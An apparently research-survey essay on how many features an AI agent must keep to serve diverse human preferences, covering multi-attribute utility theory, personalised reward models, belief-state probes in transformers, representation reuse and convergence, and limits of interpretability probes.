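Multi-attribute utility theory deals with people who care about several attributes of an outcome at once. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, which draws on Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, covers several kinds of independence between attributes. The most important here is additive independence, which means that a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute's values the same probabilities and differ only in which values occur together. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* proves that such a person's utility is a sum of functions that each depend on one attribute.

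With two attributes, the proof is short:

1. Pick a reference outcome (r₁, r₂) and give it a utility of zero.
2. An even gamble between (x₁, x₂) and (r₁, r₂) gives each attribute the same probabilities as an even gamble between (x₁, r₂) and (r₁, x₂).
3. Indifference between the two gambles means that u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, r₂) + u(r₁, x₂).
4. Each term on the right depends on only one attribute.

The homeowner who minds an unlocked door only when nobody is home violates the condition. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of "unlocked, nobody home" and "locked, somebody home", and another gives an even chance of "unlocked, somebody home" and "locked, nobody home". In both, the door is unlocked half the time and the house is empty half the time. If an unlocked, empty house is a loss of 10 and the other outcomes lose nothing, the first gamble has an expected loss of 5 and the second has an expected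 loss of 0.

This homeowner needs one extra feature, which equals 1 when the door is unlocked and the house is empty. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives forms more general than a sum from a weaker condition. For two attributes that satisfy this condition, the utility is a sum plus one product term. The list of features stays short only if people care about few such combinations.

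Additive utilities do not guarantee a short list either, because people can apply different functions to the same attribute. If one person sleeps best at 17°C and another at 21°C, a single "comfortable temperature" score cannot represent both preferences, whatever weight each person gives it.

### Models that give each person their own weights

Much of the measured evidence comes from people comparing answers written by language models. A reward model scores each answer, and the more one answer outscores another, the more likely a person is to prefer it. Developers usually train one reward model for everyone. Several groups have instead learned a few reward features from many people's choices, then used a handful of comparisons from a new person to estimate how much weight that person gives each feature.

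*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) tested its model mainly on simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons per person, the model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 new people. If each feature is as likely to be liked as disliked, then for every simulated person there is an equally common one with the opposite preferences, so a single reward shared by everyone can't predict more than 50% of choices on average.

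Barreto and colleagues also tried fitting personal weights to features from a model trained on everyone's pooled choices, but this did no better than the shared reward. Training on an average opinion can apparently discard the features that distinguish one person's preferences from another's.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compared personal weights with a shared reward on simulated and real people. Each simulated person's preferences came from a mix of the scores of ten existing reward models. The real people were annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and participants in PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of new people.

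| People | New people | Features | One shared reward | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 1,000 | 8 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Reddit annotators | 20 | 8 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| PRISM participants | 623 | 12 | 60.2% | 61.6% |

The simulated people's preferences were weighted sums by construction. For real people, the gain was at most two points, and results varied by about one point between training runs.

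Bose and colleagues had earlier reported a much stronger result, 71.0% accuracy on 643 new PRISM participants against 61.0% for a shared reward, but their later correspondence with Eldagla, Rane and colleagues indicated that a bug had affected these figures. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code put brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected answers, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%. Lee and colleagues got 59.7% from the same method on PRISM, slightly less than from a shared reward.

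Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. They studied 1,029 PRISM participants and 200 people from Community Alignment, a larger dataset from five countries. On Community Alignment, with 1 to 20 features, removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For 60 new people, fitting deviations to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and using more comparisons only brought accuracy back to that of the shared reward.

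The method could find personal preferences when the researchers planted them. In a synthetic population of 60, a person's own weights predicted their choices 40 points better than another person's weights did. Planting two opposed groups in the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to about 83%.

These tests make large, easily detected differences between people unlikely, but as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge, they don't rule out weaker or differently encoded ones. Their features came from a fixed reward model trained on pooled preferences, the kind that failed to distinguish Barreto and colleagues' simulated people. Planting a preference that those features can already express doesn't test whether the features miss other preferences. Lee and colleagues retrained the whole network, which may help explain why they found a small gain.

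*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) tested the approach on 28 volunteers. After learning from 15 choices per person, the system produced answers that the volunteers preferred to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The study did not compare these answers with ones tailored to someone else, so part of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

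### How many features the data can reveal

Lee and colleagues tried between 4 and 20 features and got the best results with 8 or 12, depending on the dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain beyond six on PRISM prompts, though language models had supplied many of the ratings. These numbers probably understate how many things people care about. Each extra feature adds a weight to estimate, and the PRISM participants in Lee and colleagues' test supplied only about ten comparisons each. That can be too little data to learn the weight of a feature that matters to someone.

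Accuracy near 60% also leaves much unexplained. Some of this is due to inconsistency or chance, and some may be due to missing features. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agree only moderately when they rate personalised answers, and that reward models trained on these ratings reach a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings.

More comparisons from the same people would solve only part of the problem, because Barreto and colleagues' error bound shrinks to zero only as the number of people grows. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. The people must also differ in how they trade one feature against another. If everyone in the sample trades floor against noise at the same rate, their choices reveal one combined score and cannot separate the two features. *Personalized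 Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies how diverse people must be for their choices to identify the shared features that matter for decisions.

### What value surveys find

Surveys of values cover much more of life than ratings of chatbot answers do. Inglehart and Welzel found two main dimensions of variation in the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world over many years. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Hofstede, another researcher of cultural values, contrasts individual with collective values.

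Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between chatbot answers that expressed different values. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle of both of Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. Because preferences vary this much within each country, knowing where someone lives is a poor substitute for asking what they want.

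An agent may need more than two features even when people's preferences differ along only two dimensions. The dimensions found in a survey describe how people differ, so they leave out any concern that everyone shares equally, such as not wanting the house to burn down. They also leave out concerns that the survey questions don't cover.

If people shared one reward and differed along two dimensions, three features would be enough to score outcomes for all of them. But the shared feature might be something like how bad most people would find an outcome, and an agent could need a detailed model of the house to calculate that.

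The available answers also limit what ratings can reveal. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from language models in the usual way, on average only 15% of a model's sets included an answer with traditional values. If the answers never differ in some feature, the ratings can't show whether people care about it. Standard training methods failed to learn either of Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions from PRISM.

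Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure from 15% to 60%, and the researchers used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights in that dataset either, so a lack of variety in the answers can't fully explain their result.

### Short texts and long futures

The features in these models mostly describe how an answer is written. Lee and colleagues used a language model to label the features learned from PRISM, and the labels included "conversational & natural" and "direct & structured". Each rater compares two short texts, so the ratings do not show how the same person would weigh a year of building work against a leaking roof, or whether they would still agree with their choice afterwards.

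The raters also compare definite texts rather than gambles, but two people can rank all definite outcomes identically and still want different actions under uncertainty. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) covers preferences whose ranking of outcomes is additive but whose utility function for choosing between gambles may not be additive.

Suppose one person scores a room by multiplying its warmth by its quietness, each rated from 1 to 3, and another adds the logarithms of the same two numbers. They rank every room identically, but not every gamble. The first person prefers an even chance of (1, 1) or (3, 3), which has an expected utility of 5, to an even chance of (1, 3) or (3, 1), which has an expected utility of 3. The second person is indifferent between the two gambles. An agent that had only seen these people compare rooms whose warmth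 and quietness were certain could not detect this difference in their preferences.

### Preferences that strain the picture

Someone who keeps insulin in the fridge wants it to stay below 8°C, so knowing the average temperature is not enough. Suppose the agent stores only the chances of exceeding 6°C and 8°C. If the fridge is certain to be at 7.5°C, those chances are 1 and 0, and a person whose limit is 7°C can't tell from them whether the fridge is too warm. Adding more thresholds narrows the gaps between them, but a person's limit can still fall inside a gap. Many people share the same limits, though, because they come from labels, laws or the freezing point of water, so a short list of thresholds could cover a lot of real cases.

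A right can add very few features and still be impossible to express as a finite weight. Suppose a guest refuses to be filmed in the bedroom, whatever the benefit. If no benefit exceeds 100, a weight of −101 on filming rules out any action certain to cause it. But a 1% chance of filming then lowers expected utility by only 1.01, so the robot would accept that chance for a benefit of 2. If the guest refuses every such risk, no finite weight is enough. The robot could still identify the risky actions from the exact posterior, but it would miss a risk whose small probability had been rounded to zero.

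Other people care about how an outcome came about. A parent may want a child to tidy their own room, but a tidy room does not show who tidied it. By Joyce's test, "the room is tidy" is too coarse a description of this outcome. Storing every history would take a lot of memory, but the agent can record who tidied the room in one bit if it knows beforehand that someone might ask.

When people care about particular individuals, the number of features needed can grow with the population. Suppose a hundred people each want the last concert ticket for themselves and don't care who else gets it. Each person's reward is 1 if they get the ticket and 0 otherwise, and reproducing these preferences takes at least 99 features. But a single feature is enough if it records whether the person being served gets the ticket. To use that feature, the agent must keep track of which person is which, not only how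 many people have tickets.

A short list of statistics can more easily cover differences in attitudes to risk, at least for a single quantity. A risk-averse person's utility is concave, so the corresponding loss is convex. If the utilities are also Lipschitz, about ε^(−2/3) statistics are enough for people with every degree of risk aversion. The same construction covers people who avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, because it only needs a limit on the total change in slope. With several attributes, the list may have to include statistics about combinations of them. *Multiattribute risk linearity* (1993) models people whose attitude to risk on one attribute depends on the others. For example, a family might risk a late grocery delivery when the fridge is full but not when it is empty.

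### What "reasonable" could mean

These cases allow several definitions of a reasonable preference. Each definition requires something different of the agent and excludes different people. In the table, ε is the permitted error, and the counts of statistics omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| A reasonable preference is… | What the agent must keep | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded utility over n listed outcomes | The full posterior, or n − 1 probabilities; when acting over time, also the transition probabilities | People who refuse a risk at any price, or care about something not listed |
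| A Lipschitz loss over d quantities | About (1/ε)^d statistics, or 1/ε for one quantity | People with sharp thresholds |
| A convex, Lipschitz loss over one quantity | About ε^(−2/3) statistics | People with sharp thresholds or a taste for risk |
| A weighted sum of d shared features | d averages for each action; when acting over time, d long-run totals for each policy | People with a concern outside the features |
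| Indifferent to every change on a list | The group each observation belongs to, which takes H(M) bits on average | People who mind one of the listed changes |

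## What trained networks keep

The counts in that table describe what an agent has to keep, but training may not make the agent keep it. Nobody trains a network on every reasonable preference. Developers train networks to predict text, label pictures or complete a fixed list of tasks, and people later ask them for something else. Only experiments can show whether a network has the features it needs for the new task.

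The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because "keep" has two meanings. A network may contain enough information for a researcher to recover a fact from it using many labelled examples, yet be unable to use that fact when a new task comes with only a few.

### Posteriors in networks that predict text

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a source prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin toss, over and over, and a reader joins at a random moment. If the reader sees 0 and then 1, the coin toss must come next. If the reader sees 1 and then 0, one of the two was the coin toss, and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both histories therefore give the same prediction for the next symbol, but different predictions for the one after it, which is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance of being 0 in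 the second.

A network that only has to predict the next symbol could merge the two histories. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained networks do this. They trained small transformers, the design behind most language models, on hidden Markov models. These are sources, like this one, whose output depends on a hidden state that changes at random. Then they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to the posterior over the hidden states.

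In one of their processes, two random bits come first and the third bit is 1 if they differ. The possible histories lead to 36 posteriors, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the posteriors explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31%. The network had kept distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next symbol. The researchers could see them only by combining the activity of all the layers, because the last layer no longer had the full pattern.

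A transformer can reread the whole sequence at every step, so Wentworth's argument about memory doesn't imply that it must store any of this. The result favours the first of the four answers. But the process had only five hidden states, so four numbers were enough to represent the full posterior.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in six open language models not trained on such processes. They prompted each language model with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. After that, the best probe for each combination of language model and process explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the true posterior.

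They also changed the activity directly. When they replaced the model's apparent posterior at the last ten letters with a different one, its next prediction changed to match. Inserting a random posterior did not have this effect.

These results have limitations. Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict well. In three of the four families of process, the probes also scored surprisingly high on control sequences without any long-range structure, though usually not as high as on the real ones. It is also unresolved whether the information beyond the next letter, which a new goal would depend on, affects what the model predicts later.

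*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another trap. Features that each cover a different part of a shared variable can together form the triangular shape of a set of posteriors, even if the network isn't representing a mixture of possibilities.

### Faint variables and separate ones

The letters a hidden Markov model emits depend on little besides its hidden state, whereas ordinary text depends on thousands of things at once. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore hid a variable in ordinary-looking prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed the model's internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the push moved to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on roughly 100 million tokens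 of this text.

The best probe explained 49% of the variation in the ideal posterior. It identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an observer who knew the whole process. Much of this came from recognising the eight directions themselves. A second network, trained on text in which the push could jump to any direction, still reached 41% on the same documents.

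Each token gave only about a tenth of a bit of evidence about the planted variable, which is probably why the network tracked it incompletely. Text gives similarly weak evidence about many things people care about. Training a network to predict favors tracking such a variable only as far as that improves predictions, no matter how much the variable matters to the person who asks about it.

A full posterior takes less storage when the world divides into independent parts, as with the twenty independent facts about a house, and networks seem to store such parts separately. Jerpelea describes a 2026 follow-up by Shai and others, in which a transformer trained on several hidden processes at once represented its belief about each in a nearly separate part of its activity. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two agents that react to each other. If beliefs about the two agents start out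 independent, they stay independent after every update, so a network can store them separately without losing information. With ten hidden states per agent, this takes 18 numbers instead of 99. Transformers trained on such interactions developed separate representations of the two beliefs.

So the first answer can require few resources when the world divides into convenient parts, as it does under the third answer. But the designers of these processes built in those parts, and a real house might not divide so neatly.

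### Reading a board from a list of moves

Board games offer a harder test, because the hidden state is large and researchers know it exactly. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes work on Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board. Researchers train a network to predict the next move from lists of moves alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that a probe could read the state of the board from the network's activity, and Adam Karvonen did the same for chess in 2024.

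How well a probe works depends on how the board is labelled. Neel Nanda and colleagues got different results when they labelled pieces black and white than when they labelled them by whose turn it was. If the network records a piece as "mine" or "my opponent's", its colour also depends on who is about to move, because a piece that is mine is black when black is to move and white when white is. A weighted sum with a cut-off can get the colour right for at most three of the four combinations of owner and player to move. A simple probe therefore can't reliably recover the colour, even though the network still contains that information.

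Vafa and colleagues object that a probe finds what the researcher looks for. Many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activity, and a probe can't tell which one the network uses. They propose watching how the network generalises instead:

1. Give every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1.
2. Retrain the network on 100 examples of move lists with these labels.
3. See what it predicts for other move lists, and repeat with 100 different sets of labels.

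A network that represents boards should give the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board, and should usually not link its labels for different boards. The table scores each property from 0 (no better than chance) to 1. The untrained networks had the same design and the same 100 examples, but had never learned to predict moves.

| Othello network | Same board, untrained | Same board, trained | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained |
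|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning to predict moves helped four of the five networks recognise the same board, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained a network to output the entire board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

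In terms of the rain example, the networks tended towards the coarsest grouping that their training task allowed. This favours the fourth answer, since the task determined which distinctions were easy to use. Arbitrary labels are an odd goal, so Vafa and colleagues also tried natural ones, such as which player has more pieces. The networks that scored better with arbitrary labels also learned the natural ones better.

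### Planets without gravity

In their most quoted result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then retrained it to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them.

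The network's force predictions were inaccurate, and a program that searches for formulas found a different law for each sample of solar systems. In one sample, the best-fitting formula depended on one of the masses but not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Part of this failure was predictable. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so training a network on positions does little to make it keep that mass. The researchers partly allowed for this. In one test they rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the planet's mass, and in another they gave the network some of the forces from each orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it did no better, so missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

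These results can be consistent with those from the probes for posteriors, because a network could contain information that a probe can find and still do badly on a new task. Shai and colleagues tested for the information with a probe, while Vafa and colleagues tested what the network does with a new task and little help. The hidden processes in the probe study were also tiny compared with an Othello board.

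### Lost distinctions and unusable formats

*Beyond Task Success*, which supplied the refinement lemma, also contains the most direct experiments on this difference. Meng and colleagues trained networks on one task, removed the final layers that produced their answers, froze the rest, and fitted a new rule on top for each new task. They call success on the new tasks "reuse". Some networks learned only the original task, while others also learned to report an extra "state" label for each input.

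On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the networks in nine matched pairs differed from their partners by an average of only 0.0036 on the original task. But on new tasks with few labels, the networks that had learned the state labels scored 0.17 higher.

The extra labels did not help everywhere. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, all fifteen networks answered every original validation question correctly. But on 1,004 new tasks that needed other distinctions, the networks with state labels did slightly worse, averaging 0.604 against 0.641. With plentiful labels, the gap shrank to 0.003.

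In a third comparison, Meng and colleagues chose new tasks that could all be answered from the state. The state had three values (match, mismatch and unknown), and the tasks asked about pairs of inputs, for example whether either was a match. With between 1 and 16 examples per state, the networks with state labels scored 0.17 higher. With full labels the gain was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Random or shuffled state labels made the networks much worse, so the gain depended on correct labels and not just on adding an extra task.

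They also varied how finely the extra labels divided the classes. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 families of five, and one family consists of maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The extra labels split each family into one to five groups, and they trained five networks of each design for every split.

| Sizes of the groups in each family | Bits left unresolved | Reuse, ResNet-18 | Reuse, DenseNet-121 |
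|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.267 | 0.281 |
| 3, 2 | 1.35 | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.300 | 0.308 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.322 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.321 | 0.326 |

Every finer split improved the average slightly for both designs. Going from no distinctions within a family to all of them added about 0.05. The bits describe the network's training labels, and the network may have learned many of the distinctions without those labels.

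The failures so far involve distinctions that training may have lost. A second kind of failure occurs when information is kept but recorded inconsistently. Suppose a robot notes the temperature of a room each morning, sometimes in Celsius and sometimes in Fahrenheit, without writing down which. Either scale would work alone, and anyone who knew the day's scale could convert the number perfectly. But "30" might mean a hot room or one just below freezing, and no single rule for reading the notes can tell which.

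Meng and colleagues created this problem deliberately by applying reversible transformations to a frozen network's output. Reuse stayed at 0.41 when all inputs shared one transformation. It fell to 0.34 with two different transformations, 0.27 with four and 0.18 with eight, and to 0.015 when the transformation varied from one input to the next. Undoing the transformations restored reuse to 0.41 in every case, so no information had been lost.

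A theorem in the paper covers both failures. A single rule can serve a new task exactly when two inputs that need different answers can never have the same representation. Two inputs may share a representation because the network merged them, or because it encoded them under different conventions and the results happen to match.

No ordinary network scrambles its output separately for each input, so the drop to 0.015 is a worst case. Milder forms of scrambling seem to occur, though. An Othello network that records pieces as "mine" uses a different convention on each player's turn, which makes colour harder for a probe to read. Keeping more information can even make a simple rule less accurate. If a new task is to tell whether two bits differ, a rule based on a weighted sum is always right when the network stores only the answer, but wrong a quarter of the time when it stores the two bits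 instead.

These experiments support the fourth answer most, because the best features depended on which tasks came next. They also show a weakness in the first answer. A full posterior is sufficient in theory, but the agent must learn how to use it for each new request, and a person may give it only a few examples.

### Whether different networks converge

If features come from the world, networks that learn in different ways should end up with similar features. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this is already happening. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, and approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks have different designs and are trained on different data or different media, such as pictures and text.

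One argument that trained networks converge on similar representations is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. This is the refinement lemma in another form. But the lemma determines only which distinctions a representation must include, not its format or any extra detail, so two networks that handle the same tasks need not have similar representations.

Similarity between networks would not show that they serve people well, since two networks can be alike because both have dropped the same details. Most large networks also learn from photographs and text that people made, so they may resemble one another because of what people choose to record.

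Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger networks can score as more similar for reasons unrelated to shared content. They estimated this effect by shuffling how inputs were paired, and corrected for it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater similarity then largely disappeared from three measures of overall structure. It survived in measures of which inputs are nearest neighbours, although the distances between those neighbours did not converge across networks.

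*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. It also notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are supposed to be converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between two networks can't settle what either of them represents, so a better test would look at how the networks use their representations in tasks.

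The remaining evidence modestly supports the third answer. If a person labels one room as tidy, two networks that give it the same neighbours would probably extend the label to the same rooms. The networks might still differ on how much tidier one room is than another, and a weighted sum of features needs that information.

### Training on many tasks

Large networks differ in too many ways at once to show whether the number of tasks causes convergence. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a world of 5,075 real cities, small enough to control. The networks receive code numbers for the cities but never their coordinates. The seven tasks are geometric, such as finding the distance between two cities or determining whether two line segments cross.

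Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. Training on distance produced thread-like shapes, while training on angle produced a smooth surface. Even two networks trained on the same task could differ considerably. Still, a probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of the networks.

Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one, even when they had no task in common. In that case, their average similarity in the middle and later layers reached about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a third task added little. The single-task networks had done their own tasks about as well, except for the crossing task, which no network could learn alone but every network could learn alongside another task. The extra tasks therefore made the networks more alike, rather than better performance. Park's networks also shared a design,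 so differences in size are an unlikely explanation.

One of Park's tasks is already a large family of questions. To answer every distance query about a city, a network needs the city's distances to 5,074 others. Three distances are usually enough to fix a point on a flat map, so a single task forces a network to keep nearly all the geometry. The second task seems to have mainly changed the format of the representation. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the world map appeared in the directions along which the activity varied most, so no probe was needed to find it.

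That network still had trouble with new facts. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and retrained the network on one task at a time. After training on angles, it could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. When the network learned the new cities through several tasks at once, some tasks, which Park calls divergent, interfered with the others. An agent with a learned map of a house might similarly learn to account for a new chair for one purpose but overlook it for another.

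The convergence is evidence that training on varied tasks leads networks to represent the variables those tasks depend on. Letcher and colleagues found something similar when a simulated arm trained on four target positions learned nearly all its dynamics. But all seven of Park's tasks depend only on coordinates, so the map would not help someone who cares about each city's population, however many geometric tasks were used in training. In Anand and colleagues' robot-arm tests, training MuZero on 45 tasks instead of 10 did not raise its success on new ones.

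So this evidence fits the third answer within the set of variables that the tasks share, and the fourth answer for the choice of that set.

### Training a summary to answer questions

If features come from tasks, a designer can choose the tasks so that the features cover a family. Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptive History Representations*, train a summary of an agent's history by making it answer questions. They tried the method on film ratings and clothing reviews, where the summary is a short written profile of a customer:

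1. An encoder reads the customer's past ratings and purchases and writes the profile.
2. A language model looks at what the customer really did next, and writes questions with known answers, such as which of two films the customer prefers.
3. A second component answers the questions from the profile alone.
4. A third chooses what to recommend, also from the profile alone.
5. The encoder earns a reward for good recommendations and for good answers, with a setting that balances the two.

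Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such a summary is sufficient if the questions are sufficient. If the summary determines the answers to the questions, and those answers determine how well every policy will do, then the summary also determines how well every policy will do.

The method deals with both of Meng and colleagues' failures, at least for questions like those it trains on. The summary has to keep the distinctions needed to answer the questions. Because one component answers them all, the summary also has to encode those distinctions in a form that a shared rule can use.

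What the summary must keep then depends on the questions. If they are about the probability of each hidden state, the summary must hold the full posterior, and the method follows the first answer. If they are only about preferences between products, it follows the fourth. Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to design a generator whose questions cover enough. Theirs bases its questions on recorded behaviour, so they may never cover a concern that is absent from the records, like the asthmatic homeowner's about fumes. The weighting of the two rewards matters too, because when most of the reward comes from recommendations, the summary is trained less to answer anything else.

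### An experiment that could separate the four answers

Each of these studies varied one thing. Meng and colleagues changed what the network learned besides its main task, Park changed the number of tasks, and Vafa and colleagues changed what came afterwards. In every study, the researchers wrote the new tasks themselves. A better test would vary training and memory together and use goals chosen by other people.

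A simulated house would be enough if it recorded everything that happened in it. Some details, like the heating, should affect many others, while some, like mud on the carpet, should last all day and affect nothing else. Researchers would train one set of agents to predict everything and other sets on different lists of chores, each with several sizes of memory. They would ask a few hundred people what they wanted done in the house only after training the agents. They would then freeze what the agents had stored and measure how much worse each agent did than one that knew the full posterior.

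| Answer | What the experiment should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| The full posterior is necessary | New goals keep exposing missing details, and losses keep falling until memory holds almost everything |
| A few statistics suffice | Losses level off at a small memory for goals of a shared form, however many people take part |
| The world supplies the features | Agents trained on different chores keep the same details and serve the new goals about equally well |
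| Values decide the features | Each agent serves people whose goals resemble its chores, and fails the rest |

The agents should learn each new goal twice, once from a few examples and once from as many as they can use. If the extra examples close the gap, the agent had kept the detail in a form that was hard to use. If they don't, the agent had lost it. The test should focus on the mud on the carpet, because remembering it does little to help an agent with prediction or most chores, but at least one person in a few hundred will probably want it cleaned up.

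## Consequences for interpretability and value learning

Besides testing how well an agent serves people, researchers can look inside its network to see what information it has kept. This is called interpretability. What they should expect to find depends on which of the four answers is right.

If an agent needs the full posterior, a researcher studying a household robot should find probabilities for many combinations of facts, including combinations nobody has asked about. If a few statistics suffice, the researcher should find only a few quantities, but these may have no everyday names. The retailer's forecaster, for example, could store expected sales at ten stock levels without storing anything a shopkeeper would call "demand".

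If a network's features depend mainly on the world, an interpretability researcher should recognise most of them and find the same ones in another network trained on different tasks. If they depend on the training goals, a robot trained only on deliveries may track the parcel but not represent mud on the carpet. The missing features would then matter as much as the ones present, but it is hard to show that a feature is missing.

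### What a probe can show

Sevetlidis points out that a successful probe shows only that this kind of probe can recover the chosen fact from this kind of data. A failed probe shows even less, because the network may lack the fact, or the probe may be too simple, poorly trained, or trained on too few examples.

A probe that reads a fact from a network doesn't show that the network uses that fact. Suppose a robot plans its routes around the furniture, and an engineer adds the time of day to its memory without changing anything else. A probe will read the time perfectly, but the robot will take the same routes as before.

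Probes can succeed even on untrained networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of networks that read lists of chess moves. On a network with random weights, probes scored 0.89 out of 1 at predicting whether a player could still castle, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the notation.

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, from its presence in the network to an explanation of what the network computes with it. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, but to support one near the top, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

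One such experiment, on a proprietary language model, split the activity for a concept into two parts, the smaller of which accounted for 6 to 7% of the variation. When the researchers swapped the smaller part for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the larger part had this effect in 5% of trials. Shi and colleagues found no replication of this result, but it suggests that the activity that accounts for most of the variation in a network need not be what drives its answers.

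How a network packs its features also affects what a probe can read. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network represents an open window, a running tap and a hot stove as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, and adds up the arrows for the features that are present. To read a feature, a probe measures how far the total points along that feature's arrow. If the hot stove is the only feature present, the readings are 1 for the stove and −0.5 for the other two, so treating negative readings as zero gives the right answer for all three.

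If all three are true, the arrows cancel and the total is the same as if none were true. No probe of any kind can then distinguish a house with three problems from a house with none. A researcher who tested a probe only on houses with one problem would not discover this.

### Known content in an unknown format

Wentworth's theorem about memory determines which observations leave the same memory, but not how the agent records them. Sevetlidis makes the same point about minimal representations, any two of which carry the same information but may look completely different. If a memory distinguishes 1,000 cases, there are 1,000! ways to assign 1,000 labels to them, and specifying which assignment a network uses takes about 8,500 bits.

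Real networks are unlikely to use arbitrary labels, because their later layers have to read what the earlier ones store, but the theorem doesn't prove this. A researcher can test what the memory contains without knowing how it is encoded. If two observations should leave the same memory, swapping the activity they produce should not change what the agent does for any goal.

### How complete sparse-autoencoder dictionaries are

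Researchers can only use a probe to test for a fact they have already chosen. To find features that nobody has named, they use sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activity by adding up a few directions at a time from a long list called a dictionary. With a complete dictionary, a researcher could check whether a household robot has a feature for fumes before anyone with asthma has to rely on the robot.

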